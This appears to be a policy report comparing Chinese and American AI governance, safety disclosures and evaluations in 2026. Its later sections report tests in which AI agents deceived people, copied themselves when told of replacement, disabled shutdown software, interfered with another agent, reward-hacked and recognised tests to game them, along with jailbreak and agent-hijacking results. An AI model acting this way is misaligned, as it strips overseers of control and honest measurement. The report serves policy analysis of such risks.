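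A foreign ministry spokesman said in September 2026 that Beijing gives the two equal weight, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Beijing's actions suggest the balance depends on the risk. The government makes companies wait months for approval of a chatbot's content, and it turned down Nvidia chips that Chinese developers wanted. It has accepted slower progress for the sake of political control and self-reliance, but there is no public example of it slowing development because a model was too capable.

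One reason may be that Chinese officials expect to manage the danger. Reuters found that they generally see AI as powerful but governable, and believe standards and state supervision can contain its risks. A state-affiliated think tank reached a similar conclusion before the escapes of summer 2026. According to AI Safety in China, it acknowledged that humans might lose control of AGI but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. People who hold this view will want better safeguards but see little need to slow down.

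Rivalry with the United States matters too. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes a China Daily editorial that described the American executives' calls for restraint as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. The newspaper compared their plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium says Beijing takes the risks seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

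The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) notes that in Washington that month, Xi repeated his words about human control but did not agree to slow down. It argues that China has good reason to refuse, because a cap on progress would come just as advantages such as its growing electricity supply were starting to matter.

Chinese policy could still change. In ChinaTalk's May 2026 discussion *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a speaker said that before Anthropic released Mythos, Chinese leaders had put AI safety on their agenda but had not decided what they thought of it. The September 2026 framework shows that the experts who advise them now take loss of control more seriously, but it doesn't show how much delay the leaders would accept.

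### American state laws

In the United States, state laws set the most detailed duties for frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using very large amounts of computing power. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers.

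The California law covers catastrophic risks from models that developers use internally, which Chinese rules mostly do not. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks, so the state may learn about a dangerous model before the public can use it. However, the companies do the assessments themselves, and no official has to approve the models.

The California law also makes a company's promises partly enforceable, because the state can fine a company that breaks its own framework. But a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change, so Anthropic could still have dropped its general pledge to pause. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also tiny for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

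New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office to oversee developers. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A narrower 2025 law in Illinois prohibits companies from using AI to provide therapy. It addresses a concern similar to the one behind China's rules on AI companions.

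The laws of California and New York directly address misuse and loss of control, unlike most of China's binding rules. Their weakness is that they mainly require disclosure, so a developer can report a serious risk accurately and on time, then continue as before.

States can also use the courts. In a child-safety lawsuit, Florida is asking a court to restrict the models OpenAI may develop, a request the law firm TLT (2026) calls unprecedented. If Florida wins, the court could limit development more directly than any state's AI law does.

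### Federal action and the White House accord

The federal government has changed its position several times. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute* recalled that as late as March 2026, it would have sounded crazy to suggest that this administration would hold back an American model for safety. Mythos appeared in April, and by June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

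By September, Trump was again dismissing safety warnings, calling them a "hoax" at the United Nations, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). But after OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model, he and the Speaker of the House summoned the heads of the leading developers to the White House.

Six companies signed the accord that followed on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that they agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for the risks. An external auditor could see problems that a published report leaves out. But a company can ignore the auditor's advice without breaking any law, and it could leave the accord if a rival pulls ahead.

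American competition law is a further obstacle. Amodei wanted a narrow exemption so that developers could agree on safety standards without facing a collusion case. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He has a point, since an agreement to delay new models could also keep prices high. But without an exemption or a federal order, developers that slow down together may be taking a legal risk.

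### Whether Beijing can stop a company at will

The technology crackdown of 2020 to 2022 is the main evidence that the Chinese government can stop a company whenever it likes. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about how treaties might fail, says that central authorities pushed the securities regulator to block Ant Group's listing after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised China's financial regulation. The post uses the case to argue that China's regulators are independent only until the politics change.

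The CAC acted almost as fast against Didi, a ride-hailing company. Days after Didi sold shares in New York in mid-2021, the CAC began a cybersecurity review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. A year later it fined the company just over 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion). In July 2021 Beijing also banned companies from making a profit on tutoring in school subjects, and most of the tutoring industry collapsed.

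In all these cases the companies had no realistic way to resist. The Manus order shows that the government still has this power and can use it against a company that has moved abroad. But the orders varied in how much they stopped. Ant kept operating without its listing, and people who already had Didi's app could keep using it. The tutoring ban came closest to what a pause in AI development would require, but it removed an industry that the government did not want, and the government very much wants an AI industry.

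These interventions concerned financial power, data, education costs or the ownership of technology, not frontier AI risks. Beijing is not publicly known to have stopped a company from training or releasing a model because it might escape control or help someone build a weapon. Regulators may have done so during registration, when a company could withdraw a model without announcing it. But that possibility is unconfirmed, so it only weakly supports the claim that state power makes Chinese AI safer.

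The clearest public example of a government halting a frontier model because of its capabilities is the American order against Fable 5, even though Washington has less power over companies than Beijing does. A government with less power can still stop more dangerous models if it learns about more of them in time. In a hypothetical example, one government can enforce every order but learns about only 40% of dangerous models in time and acts on half of those, so it stops 20%. Another government learns about 60% in time and also acts on half of those, but one in five of its orders fails in court, so it stops 24%.

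Chinese regulators depend heavily on what developers tell them before launch, because independent evaluators have no guaranteed role inside AI laboratories. The American government has the same weakness, since developers there have accepted outside evaluators only voluntarily and state laws rely on the companies' own assessments.

Schaefer thinks a major security incident could make Beijing much stricter, especially about releasing open-weight models. Based on its response to COVID-19, she expects Beijing to close itself off rather than share what had happened. It might then stop the dangerous model within China while developers elsewhere kept making the same mistake.

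## What developers test and publish about safety

Regulators in both countries learn about dangerous models largely from the companies that build them. Until late 2026, the leading American developers told the public much more about their safety tests than Chinese developers did. That November, Tencent published a system card for its flagship model, and an outside organisation published a safety assessment that DeepSeek had paid for. State direction can explain some of the earlier difference, but probably not most of it.

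### Promises made in 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish, by the next summit in February 2025, a safety framework with thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed, as did one Chinese company, Z.ai. Other Chinese companies joined later.

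AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written after a July 2025 conference in Shanghai, says that compliance with the commitments was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. A year later, the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai still had no published safety framework. All five American companies had one, but four had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

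China's own pledge came in December 2024 from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which belongs to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. The pledge's 17 signatories included Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, and its text closely follows the Seoul commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the pledge as part of a surprising consensus between leading developers in the two countries. Carnegie also noted that people had easily bypassed the safeguards of an earlier DeepSeek model, which reportedly gave one user a recipe for methamphetamine.

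Companies renewed the Chinese pledge in July 2025 under CnAISDA, the association of Chinese safety research bodies. According to AI Frontiers, the new text put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not sign it. CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget, so it could not check whether the signatories kept the pledge.

Signatures on safety pledges have been a poor guide to what companies later did. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments but published no safety framework, while DeepSeek did not sign the second Chinese pledge and later paid for an independent assessment.

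### A state laboratory's yellow and red lines

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety. This was the first detailed Chinese framework for frontier risks.

The framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, a *yellow line* that serves as an early warning and a *red line* that marks a risk the laboratory considers intolerable. Developers can release a model below the yellow line normally, with continued monitoring. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development or release. As a hypothetical example, a model that helps a skilled hacker find software flaws might cross the yellow line for cyberattacks,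 and one that carries out a whole attack alone might cross the red line.

The laboratory and Concordia also tested Chinese and foreign models in seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception and scheming by the model
- AI research that people do not control
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

Chinese evaluators had previously done little work on some of these dangers. The Shanghai researchers used Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. AI Frontiers reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the work as a sign that Chinese evaluations were becoming more like British and American ones. But AI Frontiers also judged Chinese risk evaluation to be much less mature.

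Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek still had no published frameworks almost a year later. A state laboratory may have published one first partly because it had less to lose. No company gains much by publicly testing its competitors' models, and a company that sets a red line may later have to hold back a product. State direction can make AI safer by funding an institute to do this work for everyone's benefit.

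The benefit is limited because the framework doesn't bind any commercial developer. The Chinese government supported research into catastrophic risks without requiring the companies most likely to cause them to publish anything similar. Private American developers also acted before the Chinese state did, since Anthropic's first framework dates from September 2023.

### The grades in the AI Safety Index

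The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the broadest attempt to compare developers. Its Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents and test results up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Seven experts then graded the companies in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The panel included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

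| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 |

The average score is 1.78 for the five American companies and 0.74 for the three Chinese ones. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice the gap between those averages. Both companies are American, so the difference between a market system and a state-directed one cannot explain why xAI does so much worse than Anthropic.

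The reviewers also found serious weaknesses in American companies' published frameworks. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear who could halt the use of a model without top executives' agreement. xAI had set thresholds but had no procedure linking them to release decisions, so a model could cross one without any consequence.

### Whether the index rewards publication more than safety

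A company could test its models carefully without disclosing it and get a failing grade on the index. The survey let companies fill gaps in the public record, but Z.ai was the only Chinese company that answered.

The grades for each area help show how much this matters. The table shows their averages by country on the usual American scale, where an A is 4 and an F is 0.

| Area | Five American companies | Three Chinese companies | Difference |
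|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.78 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.47 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 | 1.37 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0.11 |

The difference almost disappears for current harms. This area includes results from several public safety tests, privacy, watermarks, past incidents and military use, much of which outsiders can measure without a company's help. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, above Meta's D- and xAI's F. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected their country's regulations, so China's compulsory labels for AI content may have helped.

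The difference is largest for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, outside review of those tests and rewards for people who report flaws. Much of the evidence for this category has to come from the developer, so the objection is partly right, and the overall scores probably exaggerate how much worse Chinese models are for ordinary users. But the index doesn't show that Chinese companies are running the missing tests without reporting them, and Z.ai got an F for risk assessment even though it answered the survey.

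Publication itself also has some safety value, because other researchers can find mistakes in a published test and California can fine a company that breaks its published framework. The reviewers did not take American companies at their word either, and found that public assurances from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial behavior or what they told legislators.

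### Tencent's system card

Tencent (2026) launched its Hy4 model on 4 November and promised to release the weights and system cards within days. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) confirms that both were available on 20 November. People could therefore use Hy4 for 16 days before they could read about its safety tests. But the card came out on the same day as the weights, and the weights' release matters more than the launch because a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

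The card gives results for cybersecurity and biological safety, among other areas. *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Tencent tried to make the model less useful to hackers by keeping training material on defence, such as repairing software flaws, and removing material on exploiting flaws, taking programs apart and breaking into systems. Two of Tencent's security laboratories, Xuanwu and Keen, then audited the model and found no obvious offensive risk.

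This information is useful but leaves some doubt. Tencent says that writing a "proof of concept", a short program that demonstrates a flaw, counts as defensive. Defenders need such programs, but attackers can build on them. A model may also learn to attack systems from general programming knowledge, so removing the most obvious material does not guarantee safety. Auditors who work for the developer also have a reason to be lenient.

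Tencent also used two outside companies to review Hy4's risks. Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*, which draws on South China Morning Post reporting, identifies them as Alice, an Israeli-American start-up, and Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University.

### DeepSeek's outside assessment

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess the August version of its V4 Pro model. The resulting report, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), states that DeepSeek had no part in designing, running or interpreting the tests, and could not change or block the findings. The two agreed on the fee in advance, so it did not depend on the results.

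Concordia tested V4 Pro for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compared the model with its April predecessor, Chinese models from Z.ai and Moonshot, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran tests with and without additional safeguards, and checked whether the test questions had appeared in the model's training data. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, reports that safety improved but that people can still get around the safeguards.

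DeepSeek deserves some credit for commissioning a report that it could not block, especially as some of the findings were unflattering. But the assessment had two important limits. Concordia published it on 26 November, more than three months after the August version appeared. A report published that late can help users and improve the next model, but it can't prevent a dangerous release. Concordia also used the model only through an *API*, the connection through which software developers send requests to it, so it saw only inputs and outputs. It could not inspect how DeepSeek trained the model or how the company uses its models internally, where an accident like OpenAI's might begin.

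The claim that Concordia is independent also relies on Concordia's own description of the contract. An evaluator that earns money from developers has a reason to please them, even if the fee for one assessment is fixed. China's safety evaluators are also a small group. Concordia helped write the Shanghai framework, advises on government standards, and worked with Z.ai on the risks of its models in September.

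Some outside tests have avoided this conflict. Fangcun tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October through the public API, and said it had received no money, free computing time or special access from the company. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, calls this an unusual public assessment of a domestic model by a Chinese group. Fangcun doesn't depend on DeepSeek for income, but it would benefit commercially if more developers decided they needed outside testing.

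Other Chinese developers made changes that autumn. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, Moonshot had limited the use of its Kimi model for cyberattacks, and ByteDance had a new safety department. Together with Tencent's system card and the assessment of V4 Pro, these changes suggest that the industry was starting to take frontier risks more seriously. A few months is too short to know whether the companies will take similar steps for every major model.

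European law may be one reason for the change. The title of Concordia's assessment uses the term "systemic risk", which is also the European Union's legal term for large-scale dangers from the most capable general-purpose models. Developers who offer such models in Europe must assess these risks. The European AI Office selected Concordia as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications outside evaluators should have. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek had Europe in mind, and the September edition of TC260's framework and the American incidents of the summer could also have influenced it.

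The American lead in disclosure began with voluntary work by companies, but it no longer depends on market incentives alone, because laws also encourage companies to publish. The Future of Life Institute notes that American companies updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

### Why Chinese developers published so little before

State secrecy, the explanation most closely tied to the usual picture of China, has not kept all safety concerns from being published. Firms might avoid admitting that a prominent Chinese model is dangerous because officials would see this as damaging to the country. But the state-backed Shanghai laboratory published on catastrophic risks in 2025, and officials did not suppress Fangcun's findings about DeepSeek. *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that the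 model sometimes put finishing a task ahead of its operating restrictions. Fangcun's chief executive added that such problems were common to large models and not specific to DeepSeek.

A general ban on publishing bad news about AI is therefore unlikely, though secrecy may still apply to narrower subjects. If a model found a way into China's power grid, for example, its developer would probably tell only the Ministry of State Security. An American company would also keep the details of such a flaw secret until somebody had fixed it.

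Small safety staffs are a better explanation for some companies than for others. DeepSeek and Z.ai have far fewer resources than Google, but Alibaba and Tencent are among China's largest companies and could have hired more safety researchers years ago. The institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, despite its access to American capital. In both systems, the size of a company's safety team depends heavily on its leaders' priorities.

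A developer behind the frontier may also see less need for elaborate tests. Concordia AI's findings give this some support, as V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. But American companies started when their models were less capable than today's Chinese ones. Anthropic published its first framework in 2023, when its models were much weaker than V4 Pro. Being behind can explain why Chinese developers felt less urgency, but it doesn't justify publishing almost nothing. The gap also has more to do with chips and money than with state direction.

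The state's influence is clearer in China's content rules. To comply, a company needs staff to prepare its registration, filter training data and test for forbidden political answers, which leaves them less time to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Nobody has published figures on how much time compliance takes. Tencent published its system card and DeepSeek commissioned its assessment under these rules, so the rules don't prevent frontier testing, though they may have delayed it.

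The rules may have a greater effect on what companies see as their responsibility. The institute's reviewers criticised Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for relying on government guidance to manage the dangers of highly advanced AI, calling this "complete passivity". A company that expects officials to tell it which risks matter has less reason to look for others. This is the strongest argument that state direction reduced disclosure, but a company that doesn't want to spend money on safety could also use the government as an excuse.

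Some companies probably ran tests they did not publish. CAICT assessed AI safety and security in 2025 and invited companies to register for a new round in 2026, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. An earlier issue, *Abandoned?*, on what had become of three Chinese safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), notes that developers can sometimes run such tests without the organisation that created them. Companies may therefore still be using benchmarks that seem abandoned.

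A company's silence about safety testing is weaker evidence of neglect in a country where few companies publish their results. In an invented example, 50 of every 100 developers test for dangerous capabilities. If 40 of those 50 publish their results, 10 of the 60 silent developers (17%) have done the tests. If only 10 of the 50 publish, 40 of the 90 silent developers (44%) have done them. The same silence could therefore mean different things in China and the United States.

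Unpublished tests can still make a model safer if the developer acts on the results. Regulators can also learn about dangers from them if companies report the results honestly. But other developers can't learn from unpublished tests, and independent researchers can't check whether they were any good. Whether Chinese companies reported such results to officials also matters for assessing the effects of state direction, because firms that answer mainly to regulators have little reason to inform anyone else.

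Chinese regulators could fairly easily require developers to test for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control and to publish a summary, because many public AI services already need a security assessment before launch. This would make it much clearer which companies had been testing in private and which had not been testing at all.

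## How the models behave in safety tests, and what open weights change

Outsiders can test a model directly instead of relying on what its developer publishes. In September 2025, the US government's CAISI made the first official comparison of this kind, testing three DeepSeek models against three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The DeepSeek models were less capable and had much weaker safeguards.

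### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

One test used a common *jailbreak*, a technique for getting around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's safeguards therefore offered little protection against a person willing to use a known trick, but these figures don't show how often the models would help someone who simply asked.

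Another test measured *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker plants instructions meant to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details. The ratio alone doesn't show how often agents were hijacked, since 12% against 1% and 60% against 5% would both be twelvefold differences.

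CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

CAISI is not a neutral evaluator. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces American export controls, and the president's AI plan directs it to assess "adversary" systems. When CAISI published the results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

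But CAICT, the research academy under China's industry ministry, found weak safeguards too. In November 2025, it published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT rated two high risk, nine medium risk and four lower. In one set of tests, people without expert knowledge obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to get around their safeguards.

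CAICT had no obvious reason to make Chinese models look bad, so its results make CAISI's account of DeepSeek more believable. But CAICT tested only Chinese models, so its results can't confirm how large the gap with American models was.

### CAISI's later tests

CAISI's next evaluations focused on capability. In November 2025 it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. CAISI also found that the model agreed with Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English, so testing only in English would miss most of the censorship.

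Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, tested in April 2026, was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed.

In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average. The strongest American models completed 28.5, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model in June, completed 11. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven of ten.

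K3 did worse at writing *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. In 41 tasks, it never gained the ability to run any code on the target, which is the most serious result. The best models did so in 20 of the tasks on average.

K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. The testers had switched off the closed American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but those safeguards are on in the public versions. The comparison therefore shows which models are more capable, but it is much weaker evidence of which ones a criminal could use more easily.

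### Signs of loss of control

Weak safeguards mainly increase the risk of misuse. The risk of losing control of a model depends more on what it does when nobody has asked it to cause harm, and Chinese and American models look much more alike in this respect.

In September 2026, Reuters examined more than 200 research papers and technical reports. It found at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits of their restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*. Most of the studies were controlled experiments, many of them designed to provoke failures. Reuters found no evidence that any such agent had independently escaped to the wider internet, although Kimi K3 got around the limits of one British test environment.

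Digital Trends' *Chinese AI agents are learning the same bad habits* reports that in one of these studies, agents built on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot competed for customers in a simulated tender and made at least one false claim in 84% to 88% of sessions. Deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points when the agents tried again after earlier rounds. American models did no better. In a separate experiment at Fudan University in Shanghai, a system running on an Alibaba model copied itself without being told to after learning that it would be replaced.

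Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an American non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, told Reuters that these were the same warning signs American laboratories were seeing, in less capable systems. He didn't consider the Chinese examples particularly dangerous yet, but expected misbehaviour to become harder to deal with as agents improved.

The group Fangcun found something similar when it ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October. When warned of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The figure fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. That drop is encouraging, but the instruction helps only operators who think to include it. In another test, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite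 an instruction not to interfere.

A shared training method probably explains much of the similarity. Developers in both countries reward agents for completing tasks, and an agent may learn to raise its score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call *reward hacking*. This problem has little to do with state plans or private investors. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* quotes a June 2026 paper by Alibaba's Qwen team that describes reward hacking as "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective".

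### Concordia's risk index

Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, the main Chinese effort to track these dangers over time. Its first report covered the third quarter of 2025. According to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the platform monitored models from 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

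The platform's risk index accounts for both what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. In a simplified, hypothetical version, each model's risk is its dangerous-capability score, from 0 to 100, multiplied by the share of harmful requests that its safeguards let through. A model that scores 80 and lets through 10% would have a risk of 8, as would a model that scores 16 and lets through 50%. An index like this can rate an American and a Chinese model as equally risky even though CAISI's jailbreak test would show a large gap between them.

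Poor safeguards matter more as a developer catches up. If the weaker model's capability rose from 16 to 40 and its safeguards stayed the same, its risk would rise from 8 to 20 and the two models would no longer be tied.

Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Its platform had moved to a second version on 19 July, so a change in measurement might explain some of the increase.

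### Why the tests disagree

CAISI's jailbreak test covers only safeguards, its later reports mostly cover capability, and Concordia combines the two. Even if none of the testers made a mistake, a Chinese model could do badly on the jailbreak test, look less dangerous in the later reports, and come out about average in Concordia's assessment.

Testers also choose questions based on their own concerns. CAICT observed that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether a model complies with Chinese laws, policies and values. A high score on a Chinese safety test may therefore be weak evidence that the model would refuse to help with a cyberattack.

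The results also go out of date quickly. CAISI's 94% figure is for a model from May 2025, and DeepSeek has released several generations since. Fangcun found that V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models in several areas, including access to dangerous tools. The 2025 figure is therefore not a reliable guide to DeepSeek's current models, though they still have faults.

Another problem is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional. Fangcun warned of the same problem in V4.1 Flash.

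Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects a test, but misbehaves 40% of the time otherwise. If it detects half of all tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 20%. If a later version detects three-quarters, they will measure 10% and may conclude that the model has become safer, although it behaves the same in real use. This problem affects models from both countries and makes small differences between their test results hard to trust.

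Testers' commercial and political interests matter less when rival testers agree. CAISI and CAICT both found weak safeguards in Chinese models in 2025, and the studies Reuters reviewed found similar signs of deception in Chinese and American models. The evidence for both findings is therefore fairly good, but the size of the gap between Chinese and American safeguards is much less certain.

### How open weights change the risk

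Most leading Chinese models have open weights, unlike most leading American ones. This difference may matter more than any test score, because people who download a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

| Protection | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Works unless users get around it | Users can remove it |
| Monitoring and filters | The developer runs them | Whoever runs the model decides |
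| Banning dangerous users | Possible | Impossible for downloaded copies |
| Repairing a newly found flaw | The developer can fix it for everyone | Old copies keep the flaw |
| Withdrawing the model | Possible | Impossible |
| Outside inspection | Limited to what the developer allows | Anyone can examine the parameters |

The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse some requests, monitors how people use it, and can cut off their access. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor them or cut them off. The refusal training remains, but people with the weights can often undo it easily, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

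Publishing the weights also makes mistakes permanent. If a developer discovers that its closed model is better at cyberattacks than it realised, it can restrict the model the same day. With an open-weight model, the developer can warn people and release a safer version, but criminals have no reason to switch to it. *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) describes the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models as a limit on any safety policy that relies on developers to control their models.

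How much harm open models add depends on what else a criminal could use. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Better closed models exist, but they have safeguards, and their developers can ban people. For somebody whom OpenAI or Anthropic would ban, the most capable open model may be the best one available for cyberattacks, even if it is far behind the frontier.

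The narrower gap also leaves defenders less time to make repairs, and a hospital or small utility may need more than four months to replace old software.

A long run of UK AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro got less far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Claude. Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate. If K3 has a 10% chance of completing the simulated attack, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The 10% figure is a rough estimate based on one success in ten tries, and real attackers would do worse because the simulated network had no active defenders and set off no alarms.

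Open weights also have safety benefits. Researchers can examine how a model works internally, which some of UK AISI's safety research requires. A hospital or bank can run a model without sending private data to its developer. The developer cannot suddenly change or withdraw a model that other people's systems depend on. Defenders can use open models as well. Lawfare describes a company that used one on its own computers to respond to an attack within hours.

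Open weights make safeguards more likely to fail, but they also make it more likely that someone will find a fault. Finding a fault has limited value, because it doesn't remove the fault from copies that people already have. For models with little dangerous capability, the benefits of openness probably outweigh the risks. As open models become able to carry out whole attacks, it matters more that they can't be recalled.

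Because people in any country can download the weights, most of the harm from Chinese openness could fall outside China.

### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

This risk results from state direction if Beijing decided that Chinese models should be open. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that it did, in a joint report published on 20 November. The committee calls open release a deliberate strategy "to expand global dependence", backed by state policy and capital. It compares Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying despite warnings from Congress because it was cheap and worked well. The committee is part of a rival government, and its first recommendation is to build an American alternative.

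There is some evidence that the state has encouraged open-source development. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* notes that China's 2021 Five-Year Plan made open-source code a priority because the government thought it sped up scientific and technological development. The plan predates ChatGPT and didn't tell any company to give away a frontier model.

Beijing has also allowed the releases to continue. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials were willing to accept whatever risk came with publishing the weights of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It adds that China benefits when people around the world build on Chinese technology and think better of the country for sharing it.

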